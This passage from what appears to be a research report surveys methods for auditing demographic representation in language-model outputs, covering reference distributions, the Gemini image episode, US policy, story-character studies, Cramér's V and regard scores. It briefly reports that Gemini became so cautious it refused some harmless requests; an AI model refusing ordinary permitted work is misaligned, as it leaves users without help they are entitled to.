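HELM counts female and male words, which leaves out non-binary people. Adding a third list containing "they" would not solve this, because the word is usually plural. A coreference program can pick out the cases where "they" refers to one person, but the auditor still has to decide whether that person is non-binary or the writer never mentions their gender. Finkley and colleagues put "they" in a neutral category with "it", which is reasonable for animals, but in texts about people such a category could merge these two cases. Ekstrand and colleagues avoid this by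 keeping a third gender category separate from "unknown".

Labeling gender and race separately can also hide how many people belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. Suppose a set of stories has 50 women and 50 men, and 50 of these people are Black and 50 are White. Both distances from equal shares are zero, yet the stories might include 25 Black women or none. To find out, the auditor has to label both traits for each person and count the combinations. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Ekstrand and colleagues got more than 11 million when they crossed all nine of their categories, which included occupation and the age of the article, but each ranking in the competition's main task held only 500 articles.

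Pronouns seldom reveal a person's religion, disability or sexual orientation, and names are at best a rough clue. Auditors mostly have to rely on texts that state these traits, and writers may mention a trait only when they think it is unusual or relevant. The resulting share measures how often texts mention a trait, which may be far from the share of people who have it.

Methods built for English can fail in other languages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, found that most fairness datasets are in English only. Estonian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a pronoun count cannot separate women from men. French "son" and "sa" can each mean "his" or "her", and the choice depends on the noun that follows. A translated word list that treated "sa" as female would count "sa mère" as a reference to a woman's mother even when it means "his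 mother". In Spanish, the grammatically feminine "la víctima" can refer to a victim of any gender, but "ingeniera" does identify an engineer as a woman, while the English word "engineer" does not indicate gender.

### How fine should the labels be?

The case for coarse labels is that they cost less and make audits easier to compare. A fixed public list gives every auditor the same count for the same text, while a model judge may give a different count after its developer updates it. Ekstrand and colleagues also considered the flaws in their gender data less serious because they were calculating totals rather than making decisions about individuals.

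Some errors matter less when an auditor compares models. With the error rates in the example above, a model whose characters are 2% women would be measured at 6.7%, and one with 4% would be measured at 8.4%. Both figures are far too high, but the models are still in the right order. The comparison is reliable only if the method makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models.

An auditor can't measure how often texts discuss a group that has no label. HELM's racial scores have no label for Black people, so comparing them can't show which of two models writes more about Black people, however many texts the auditor collects. Coarse labels are also hard to refine later, because splitting a "neutral" or "White" total into its parts requires going back to the texts. An auditor who can apply finer labels should therefore record them, including "unknown", and merge them only when a comparison with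 older results requires it.

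## What should the observed shares be compared with?

An audit might find that 20% of the engineers a model names are women, but the auditor needs a reference distribution to turn that measurement into a score. HELM uses equal shares. Other audits use labour statistics, the documents a search could have returned, or what people write when given the same prompt. Different references can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text.

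### One output, three verdicts

Suppose a model connected to a document collection names 1,000 engineers across many answers, and 200 of them are women. Women hold 16% of engineering jobs in the users' country, and 30% of the relevant documents are about women. With two groups, the total variation distance is the gap between women's observed share and their reference share.

| Reference | Women's reference share | Distance | Observed share ÷ reference share | Verdict |
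|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | Too male |
| Workforce | 16% | 0.04 | 1.25 | Slightly too female |
| Relevant documents | 30% | 0.10 | 0.67 | Too male |

The choice of reference can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model uses the same collection, and 40% of the engineers it names are women. Its share is closer than the first model's to equal shares (a gap of 0.10 versus 0.30) but further from the workforce share (0.24 versus 0.04). Both models differ from the documents by 0.10, the first because it names too few women and the second because it names too many.

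In a smaller audit, the four-point gap from the workforce share of 16% could easily be due to chance. With only 100 engineers' names, each an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval around 20% would run from about 13% to 29%. The auditor would need roughly 400 names for the interval to exclude 16%, and more in practice because models tend to return the same famous people repeatedly.

When a group's reference share is low, the distance also stays small even if the group disappears from the output. A model that named no women would score 0.50 against equal shares but only 0.16 against the workforce, and omitting a group that makes up 1% of a population would add only about 0.01 to the distance. This is a serious weakness in an audit meant to detect erasure. Dividing the observed share by the reference share helps, because the result is zero whenever a group is missing, however small the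 group.

### Where a reference can come from

A target of equal shares requires no outside data, which makes it practical for a benchmark like HELM that covers many unrelated tasks. But the target depends on how many groups the auditor lists. HELM lists three racial groups, so the target for each is a third. Adding the missing list for Black people would lower it to a quarter. Adding a list for non-binary people would make the target for each gender a third, which few defenders of parity would want.

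Population shares don't have this problem, since splitting one group in two leaves the targets for the others unchanged. But the auditor has to choose which population to use. Hispanic people are about a fifth of the US population but a much smaller fraction of the world's, and a chatbot may have users in every country. The choice hardly matters for gender, because women are close to half of most populations, so an auditor would reach nearly the same verdict on the engineers as with equal shares.

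Demographic shares within engineering depend on the country, the year and which jobs count as engineering. Labour statistics also describe people who work as engineers now, while a list of notable engineers covers a couple of centuries and favours people who became famous. The statistics are therefore a reasonable reference for stories set in a present-day office, but a poor one for a list of great bridge builders.

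Comparing the observed shares with those among relevant documents helps an auditor see whether the system changes the representation in its collection. In the example, women's share fell by ten points between the documents and the answers, which suggests that the retriever or the model caused the drop. But this comparison doesn't detect bias in the collection itself. If only 5% of the relevant documents were about women, a system that named 5% women would get a perfect score. The competition that Ekstrand and colleagues describe combined this reference with a target from outside the collection.

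Human writing on the same prompt is a useful baseline for fiction, where there is no workforce or archive to match. Finkley and colleagues use it for animal stories. This comparison can show whether a model is more skewed than human writers, but not whether those writers were fair, so a model that copied their habits exactly would score perfectly.

Finally, the request itself can set the reference if the user specifies a group. If someone asks for five women who were engineers, the reference is 100% women and any man on the list is an error. This reference changes from prompt to prompt, so an auditor can't pool such requests with open ones. Many requests don't mention a group and so have no reference of this kind.

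### Parity, accuracy and the request

The best case for parity is that text shapes expectations. A student who reads about engineers may partly be working out who gets to become one. If the model names few women because the workforce has few, it passes on to a great many readers a pattern that past discrimination helped to create. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) that AI can increase "the speed and scale at which harmful biases manifest". NIST doesn't call for parity, but HELM's developers built it into their measure.

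This argument relies on an effect on readers that word counts can't measure. Even if the effect is real, it is a reason to name more women, not to name exactly 50%. Readers who see equal numbers of male and female engineers might also conclude that the profession has no imbalance left to fix. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, arguing that when people ignore past discrimination, they more easily attribute present gaps to innate differences between groups.

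The case for matching real-world shares is that people use models to learn about the world, and a model that misrepresents who works in engineering leaves them with false beliefs. The Trump administration takes this side in its executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which objects that "ideological biases or social agendas" can make a model's output less accurate.

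This is hard to dispute for a question such as "what share of engineers are women?", but it has much less force for lists. An all-male list and an all-female list can both consist entirely of real engineers, so neither need contain a false statement. Accuracy would favour one of them only if readers took the list as a representative sample, and "five notable engineers" doesn't imply one. The facts also don't determine a single reference, since the 16% and the 30% in the example are both true figures about different things.

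A third position is that the output should follow the request. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting, should get what they asked for. Following the request respects the user's purpose and leaves the developer less room to impose its own preferences.

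A request for "an engineer" doesn't specify a gender. Raghavan suggested that users may want to see a range of people, but this is a guess and doesn't settle how wide the range should be. Wang and colleagues recommend offering the user options. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google's translation tool responded to "o bir doktor" with both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". That works for a short sentence, but a chatbot that offered alternatives before every list or story would be tedious. The user's wishes also can't settle everything, because the engineers whom the model leaves out have an interest in the answer too.

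### When fairness requires treating groups differently

All of this assumes the auditor knows what kind of question the model is answering. Wang and colleagues think fairness research has mostly skipped this step and treated any difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But some differences are real and relevant. For instance, the military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that treats the sexes alike on this point is wrong.

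Wang and colleagues sort tests by what the prompt specifies. Descriptive tests use questions whose answers depend on facts, such as "Are women underrepresented among engineers?" If the answer depends on values, as with "Should universities try harder to recruit women as engineers?", the test is normative. The prompt "Tell me a story about an engineer" fits neither category because it doesn't specify whether the story should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues call tests with such prompts correlation tests, and more than half of the benchmarks they reviewed were of this kind.

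Most representation scores for open-ended writing belong there too, so better labour statistics can't settle which reference is right for them. The auditor has to make a value judgement, and readers can dispute it only if the auditor states it.

To test whether models recognise differences that matter, Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. They then computed two scores:

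$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On the questions that call for a distinction, *A* counts the times the model picks the correct group, *B* the times it picks the wrong group, and *C* the times it treats the groups alike. On the other questions, *D* and *E* count the times it wrongly singles out the first or second group. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. On the first kind, it picks the correct group 600 times, picks the wrong group 100 times and treats the groups alike 300 times. On the second kind, it singles out a group 200 times. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

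Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing gives about 0.33. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware further. In one case, a model correctly reported that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was after it was given such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but also made models more likely to draw distinctions where none belonged.

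Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that some of these failures come from how the question is asked. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. Of the five prompting methods they compared, this one gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They infer that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule.

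That experiment used only the four normative sets, whose answer keys reflect contestable values. Under one key, the correct answer is to try to raise the number of Black Americans among postsecondary teachers but not among sewing machine operators. Someone who opposes affirmative action would call the first answer wrong, so a higher score partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the key. Wang and colleagues accept this, let users choose the sets whose values they share, and generally advise against averaging scores across sets.

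### The Gemini images

Applying one target to every request can produce inaccurate results, as happened with Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Early that month, Google added a feature that created images of people. According to Raghavan, Google had tuned it to show a range of people, partly because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Users soon circulated historically inaccurate pictures, including the racially diverse Nazis that Wang and colleagues cite. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or left out White people.

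Google suspended generating images of people on February 22. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan also said the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

Google said it aimed for variety, not exact parity, but a parity score would not have revealed the problem. If a model depicted German soldiers of 1943 as members of four ethnic groups in equal numbers, its distance from equal shares would be zero, the best possible score. The mistake was to apply a target that made sense for "someone walking a dog" to requests where the historical record determines who should appear. This doesn't show that variety was the wrong target for generic requests, and Raghavan continued to defend it for them.

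An auditor can make the same mistake by scoring a mixed set of prompts against one reference. Separating the prompts first is better. The reference is the request itself when the user names a group, and the historical record when the prompt concerns a documented event. For the remaining open prompts, the auditor should publish the observed shares and their distances from more than one reference, so that readers who reject the auditor's choice of reference can still use the results.

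### What US officials ask for

NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as voluntary guidance. It recommends that organisations use bias benchmarks suited to the system's purpose, document the benchmarks' limits, and test prompts that give little context, such as "leader". It also recommends checking training data for balance and coverage of demographic groups, and developing specific measures with domain experts and affected communities.

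None of these recommendations sets a target share. NIST says that image generators underrepresent women and racial minorities when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, but doesn't say what share would be enough. It acknowledges in a footnote that the right baseline for a disparity between groups can be hard to establish, and that people may therefore disagree about whether the disparity is a harm. An organisation could follow this guidance and still compare the 20% share of women among engineers with any of the three references.

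The executive order of July 23, 2025 binds federal agencies when they buy language models, but does not bind the private market. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the definition of truth-seeking, which prioritizes historical accuracy. ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, a summary in a database of AI policies, adds that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, and that the order directed the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance and allowed exceptions for national security systems.

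The Gemini soldiers would clearly fail the order's standard. The order gives much less guidance on "name five engineers", because several references are factual and any list of real engineers is accurate. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objects that agencies will withhold contracts based on their own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality. It predicts that this will promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

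NIST and the White House disagree more about what to do about a skew than about whether to measure it. NIST suggests re-sampling or re-ranking content to reduce representational bias. A developer who did this to raise women's share of engineers to 50% might have trouble selling the model to a federal agency that regarded parity as an ideological judgement. Measuring and publishing the share would carry much less risk.

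NIST is now revising its guidance. According to NIST, the White House instructed it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The Generative AI Profile accompanies the first version of the framework, so NIST will probably have to revise or replace the profile too.

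## Who appears when models write stories and invent people?

When someone asks for a story about a bear or a lawyer, the model has to invent the character. There is no correct gender for that character, so the model's choice shows what it does by default. Researchers have used such requests to study how models portray talking animals, invented workers and families in India. Their results can look contradictory. GPT-4o, for example, writes mostly women when the character has a job but almost never makes an animal character female.

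### Talking animals

Finkley and colleagues had six models continue the line "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total.

The models used masculine pronouns for the animal in 40.6% of stories and feminine pronouns in 2.2%. They used neutral pronouns, almost always "it", in 38.2%, and in the other 19% they used no pronoun and repeated a phrase such as "the bear". The last column of the table covers only the stories with masculine or feminine pronouns. It shows the total variation distance between their shares and an equal split, with a maximum possible value of 0.5.

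| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Two-group distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 0.28 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 0.47 |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 0.45 |
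| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 0.25 |

Just over half of the female characters were cats, including all nine that Mistral wrote. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. Claude was the only model that wrote at least one female character for every animal. Changing the temperature made little difference.

The human figures come from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same line. The instructions described it as a study of prediction so that respondents would not think about gender. The data-journalism outlet The Pudding recruited them from its readers through social media and email, and offered a chance to win merchandise. These volunteers may write differently from the general public or from children's authors. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that published books are also skewed, with most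 of the 13 most common animals in 300 popular children's books usually male, and frogs and wolves male more than 90% of the time.

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. But the people saw only the river version of the line. On that version, the models wrote female characters in 2.8% of stories, a gap of slightly less than fivefold. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did, 31.6% against 39.9%.

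### What a two-group score hides

Of the 10,186 stories that gave the animal a gender, 9,673 (95%) made it male, which produces the distance of 0.45. The score correctly indicates a severe skew, but it doesn't show that more than half of the models' stories gave the animal no gender.

This omission distorts the comparison between models. OLMo 3 scores 0.28, close to the human 0.25, but female characters appear only about a quarter as often in its text as in human text. Claude had a slightly larger share of female characters than OLMo 3 but scores much worse because its share of male characters was three times as large. GPT-5.1 and Mistral have nearly the same score, although GPT-5.1 wrote male characters more than twice as often.

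Treating "neutral" as a third group would include the stories without a gender in the calculation, but the auditor would then need a reference share for it. Equal shares would mean that a third of animals should have no gender, which is hard to justify. The human stories are another possible reference. On the river prompts, the three-way distance between the models and the respondents is 0.19, and neutral is the only category where the models' share is higher. A simpler approach is to publish all three shares and the split among the stories that assign a gender.

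### Does neutral language erase women?

Finkley and colleagues summarise their argument as "neutrality bites". A model that seems to avoid gender bias by writing "it" still makes nearly every gendered character male, so female characters almost disappear from its stories while male ones remain common. The researchers argue that this matters because readers want to see people like themselves, and because seeing a group in stories shows everyone else that it belongs. They want developers to spread genders more evenly across characters instead of suppressing gendered language. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, told UW News that AI companies may be using neutrality to avoid bias, but that outsiders can't examine the models closely enough to confirm this.

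There is also a good case for neutral language. The prompt doesn't give the bear a gender, so a model that writes "the bear" adds nothing the user didn't ask for. Children can then imagine the character as they like, and the model doesn't have to make every character male or female. Finkley and colleagues agree that neutral language can be inclusive, especially for people. They doubt that it is inclusive in these stories, because the models called a single animal "they" in only two of them, and "it" does little to suggest a non-binary character. Readers may also assume that an ungendered character is male. Survey respondents who chose a gender for the animal chose male three times out of four.

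The evidence is mixed on whether neutral language mainly replaces female characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and had the second-highest share of female characters, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. This suggests that neutral language mostly replaces male characters. But the comparison with human respondents suggests the opposite. On the river prompts, the models' share of female characters was about 80% lower than the respondents', while their share of male characters was only about 20% lower. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare one model before and after the kind of training that Walsh suspects.

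### Mostly women at work

Stories about human workers have nearly the opposite skew. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to begin a story about someone in one of 106 occupations, and repeated each request 75 times. They required a full name for the character and used a program to infer gender from it. The program's labels were right for 98.77% of 3,000 stories checked by hand. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of a model's main characters. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached that share in only five.

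The models overrepresented women by either reference. Women had well over an equal share, and the models' male shares were on average 14 to 29 percentage points below US labour statistics.

The prompts may explain part of the difference from the animal stories, because a model that must supply a full name can rarely avoid indicating gender. Finkley and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained their models to avoid stereotypes about doctors and flight attendants, which researchers and journalists often test, but have not done the same for talking animals. A gender score from one kind of story therefore poorly predicts the score from another.

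Despite the surplus of women in the models' stories, the ranking of occupations by share of men still largely matched stereotypes. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking with one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings of how male each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics, though for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 against 0.54). Raising women's share in every occupation need not change the order. If it rises from 90% to 98% among nurses and from 15% to 60% among engineers, nursing is still the more female job.

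The surplus of women is not always so large. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender gap of about 2% in stories about 25 occupations, but gaps of more than 10% for ethnicity. Counting characters also doesn't show how stories portray them. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) study this in *Once Upon a Bias* by comparing bedtime stories for daughters and sons.

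### Measuring links between traits with Cramér's V

Cramér's V measures how strongly two traits go together, such as gender and occupation. Suppose a model invents 100 women and 100 men:

| | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 80 |
| Men | 80 | 20 |

If gender and job were unrelated, each cell would hold 50 people. For each cell, the auditor squares the difference from this expected count and divides by the expected count, which gives 30²/50 = 18. The four cells add up to 72, a total known as chi-squared (χ²). For *n* people and a table with *r* rows and *c* columns, the formula is:

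$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\times\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

Here V is the square root of 72/200, or 0.6. It is 0 when the traits are unrelated and can be at most 1.

V compares each job with the model's own overall mix of men and women, so it can be low even when the model represents the groups unequally. If a model invented 180 men and 20 women, and half of each group were engineers while the other half shared a second job, V would be 0 even though 90% of the people were men. HELM's association formula would give 0.4 for both jobs because it compares each job with equal shares of men and women.

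In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) built their Persona Brainstorm Audit on this measure. They asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" at a time and collected 10,000 profiles from each. Every profile stated a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest, so the researchers did not have to guess anyone's group. They used GPT-5 and human checks to merge the many terms into broader categories.

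They then computed V for the 16 pairs that match one of the first four traits with one of the last four. Because the same V can indicate a stronger link in a table with more categories, they rescaled the scores using conventional thresholds for small, medium and large effects. A rescaled score above 1 means "very high" bias. GPT-5 scored 0.40 for gender and education, 1.07 for gender and occupation, and 1.37 for ethnicity and occupation. Across the 12 models, gay, lesbian and bisexual characters clustered in creative jobs, and most models rarely made them engineers.

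These scores treat unrelated traits as the ideal, which is a demanding standard because ethnicity and occupation are related in most real populations. The word "diverse" in the prompt may also affect the results, because generating 20 people who differ from one another doesn't show what a model does when a user asks for one person. However, the ranking of models is fairly stable. Cao and colleagues got similar results for most trait pairs with 5,000 to 20,000 profiles per model.

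### When the commonest group takes every place

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate more than 1.5 million profiles for 41 US occupations. Compared with labour statistics, the models underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. These differences don't sum to zero because a worker can belong to more than one category in the statistics.

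The models also tended to give almost everyone in an occupation the same gender, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. This would happen if a model usually produced the most likely option. In an occupation where 60% of real workers are women, a model that always produced the more likely gender would produce only women.

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, found a similar pattern in an audit of caste and religion. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked it to mention the main participants' caste where relevant. The researchers labelled every story by hand and compared the results with the 2011 census. They sorted castes into the government's categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and the "General" castes, which include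 the traditionally dominant ones.

The researchers first sent each request 100 times, each time in a new conversation. In the birth stories, General castes exceeded their share of the population by 34 (Odisha) to 54 (Uttar Pradesh) percentage points. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. The effect on caste was inconsistent across states and wordings. When they asked for "another" birth story, General castes fell below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed above it in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. When they asked for "a different" one, the caste shares in Rajasthan came close to the census, but General castes were overrepresented in the other three states. These results are less certain than the first results because the significance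 test assumes independent stories, and each new story depended on the earlier ones.

Religion changed even less. Hindus remained overrepresented in three states. In Odisha, some stories shifted to tribal religions, but few to Islam. Many of the new stories used the word "tribal" without naming a tribe, and invented caste names were most common there. These stories would count as an improvement in diversity, although they describe the groups vaguely or wrongly.

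The wedding stories contained far more marriages between caste groups than really occur. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model chose each partner's caste separately. If group *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the population, independent choices would produce mixed marriages at this rate:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

With three groups at 30%, 50% and 20%, the formula gives a rate of 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 62%, however strongly real families discourage such marriages. The rates in the stories were mostly close to the formula's predictions. A model can therefore get each group's share right and still misrepresent how the groups relate to each other.

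Seth and colleagues conclude that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which a group's modest lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. They point out that Muslims hardly appeared in the stories, even though Muslims are 14% of India's population and plenty of digital text exists by and about them. If this conclusion is right, adding more varied training data may not be enough. The evidence is indirect because the researchers tested one model and could not inspect its training data, but the occupation profiles make the explanation more plausible.

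### Searching for stereotypes in ten languages

An audit that checks only gender or caste cannot find skews in other traits. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the AI-testing company Giskard, covered many more. The researchers fixed one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and let the model choose the rest. Combining 79 possible traits with 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to jail, gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material into ten languages, and 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories.

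Three language models, two of which had also written some of the stories, then labelled each main character on 19 attributes, including gender, religion, education and housing. The label was "unknown" when the models disagreed or the story gave no evidence. The researchers checked 30 stories by hand. The automatic labels contradicted theirs in 4.8% of cases and, in another 8.7%, missed a trait the researchers had identified. All 30 stories were in English or French, so the error rates in the other eight languages are unknown.

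The researchers used a version of Cramér's V that corrects for its tendency to run high in small samples, and kept the pairs of attributes with a strong enough link. Within those, they looked for specific traits with a high lift, the probability of trait *b* among characters with trait *a*, divided by its probability among all characters:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters worked in the arts but 29% of non-binary characters did, the lift would be 2.9. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2.

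This threshold makes some gender stereotypes impossible to detect. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women. Even if every administrative assistant it wrote about were a woman, the lift from that job to "woman" would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The lift from "woman" to the job could still pass, because the prompts in that test set the gender, with equal numbers of women, men and non-binary characters, and the lift can therefore reach 3. The method is much better at finding links to rare traits than to common ones, so a short list of gender associations is weak evidence that a model has few gender stereotypes.

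The search produced 1,580 associations, which 247 people in the UK rated for harm. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and roughly 200 others. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked jobs in business, finance and law to being Jewish. The harmful list also includes a link between low income and basic education, which most raters thought was common in reality. These counts depend on the raters' judgement, and about 90% of the panel was White.

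The prompt's language had a large effect on which harmful associations a model produced. Roughly half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them. For example, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated when prompted in English, but they linked rural living to illiteracy almost entirely in languages associated with developing countries.

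### Are newer models more balanced?

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 82% of its main characters were men. Newer models' main characters were mostly female, so the evidence shows one imbalance replacing another rather than steady improvement. The researchers think developers' later training on example answers and human preferences caused the change. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

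In other comparisons between versions, newer models do worse. GPT-5.1 made animals male in 65.2% of stories, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o, and made them female less often. In the Persona Brainstorm Audit, the average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. The newer models may score higher because they write more coherent characters, whose name, education, job and hobbies fit together, and V would measure that coherence as bias.

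StereoTales covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Le Jeune and colleagues found no difference between small and large models in the number of harmful associations. Models that users ranked higher on a public leaderboard produced slightly more of them, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Models from the same company can skew in opposite directions. About 60% of GPT-5 Mini's main characters were men, while GPT-5.4's skewed toward women.

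These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities, and "more balanced" could refer to either the share of women or the link between gender and occupation. A developer can raise the share of women in every occupation without weakening that link, and Chen and colleagues' rankings suggest this has happened.

Users can't reliably fix the problem with an instruction. Cao and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes and found no significant reduction for any pair of traits. Le Jeune and colleagues reduced harmful associations by telling models not to rely on stereotypes, but asking for "fairness and objectivity" had little effect. Most people who want a bedtime story will add neither instruction, so auditors should also test requests without them.

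## How are differences in description and treatment measured?

Texts can cover two groups equally often but describe them differently. For example, a model might write 100 biographies of surgeons, half about women and half about men, but praise the men's operations and the women's kindness. To detect this, auditors score the language of each text and compare the groups' scores, or look for words that appear more often in one group's texts. They use counterfactual tests to detect differences in how a system treats its users.

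### Toxicity, sentiment and regard

A toxicity classifier, trained on texts that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable, estimates the probability that a new text is abusive. It can detect slurs and threats, but it would probably give all 100 surgeon biographies a score near zero, because chatbots usually describe people politely.

A simpler method is to count the share of each group's texts that contain at least one word from a list of hurtful words. Anyone can inspect the list, but word matching can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of one, or from a word such as "queer" that many people use about themselves. It also misses insults made of ordinary words, such as "she operates well for a woman".

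Sentiment classifiers label the tone of a text as positive or negative. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) scored each sentence of a story as +1 or −1 and averaged the scores. A story with eight positive sentences and two negative ones would get 0.6.

A cheerful text can still belittle the person it describes. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, therefore introduced regard, the attitude a text conveys towards a group. They labelled model-written texts by hand for both sentiment and regard, and built a classifier to score regard in new texts. The two measures should disagree about these sentences:

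- "She was thrilled to spend another day fetching coffee for the surgeons." The sentiment is positive, but the regard is low.
- "Hundreds wept at the funeral of the surgeon who had saved their children." The sentiment is negative, but the regard is high.

Gadhia and colleagues used a later version of the regard classifier, which estimates the probability that a sentence's regard is positive, negative, neutral or something else. For a story of *K* sentences, the score is:

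$$\text{regard}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[P_{\text{positive}}(j)-P_{\text{negative}}(j)\right]$$

The open model OLMo 3 wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, with each worker's gender stated in the prompts. Before the model was trained on example answers and preferences, its stories about women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on regard than its stories about men. Sentiment did not differ significantly, so measuring only sentiment would have missed the gap.

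Occupation affected regard far more than gender did. Stories about teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations higher than stories about mechanics. If a model makes most of its teachers women and most of its mechanics men, its men will have lower average regard even if it describes men and women in the same job identically. An auditor should therefore compare women and men within each occupation. The classifier may also contribute to the gap between occupations, because it could rate a competent mechanic below a competent professor simply for the job.

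### Words typical of one group

Marked words are words that appear significantly more often in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of a comparison group. They let an auditor see what differs between the descriptions, whereas a classifier reduces a text to a score.

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, illustrates the basic calculation. Suppose "driven" accounts for 25 of the 500 adjectives in texts for men and 10 of the 600 in texts for women. Adding one to each count avoids division by zero, and the odds ratio is then:

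$$\text{OR}=\frac{26/476}{11/591}\approx 2.9$$

The paper prints 2.47, apparently an arithmetic slip. A ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of the texts for men.

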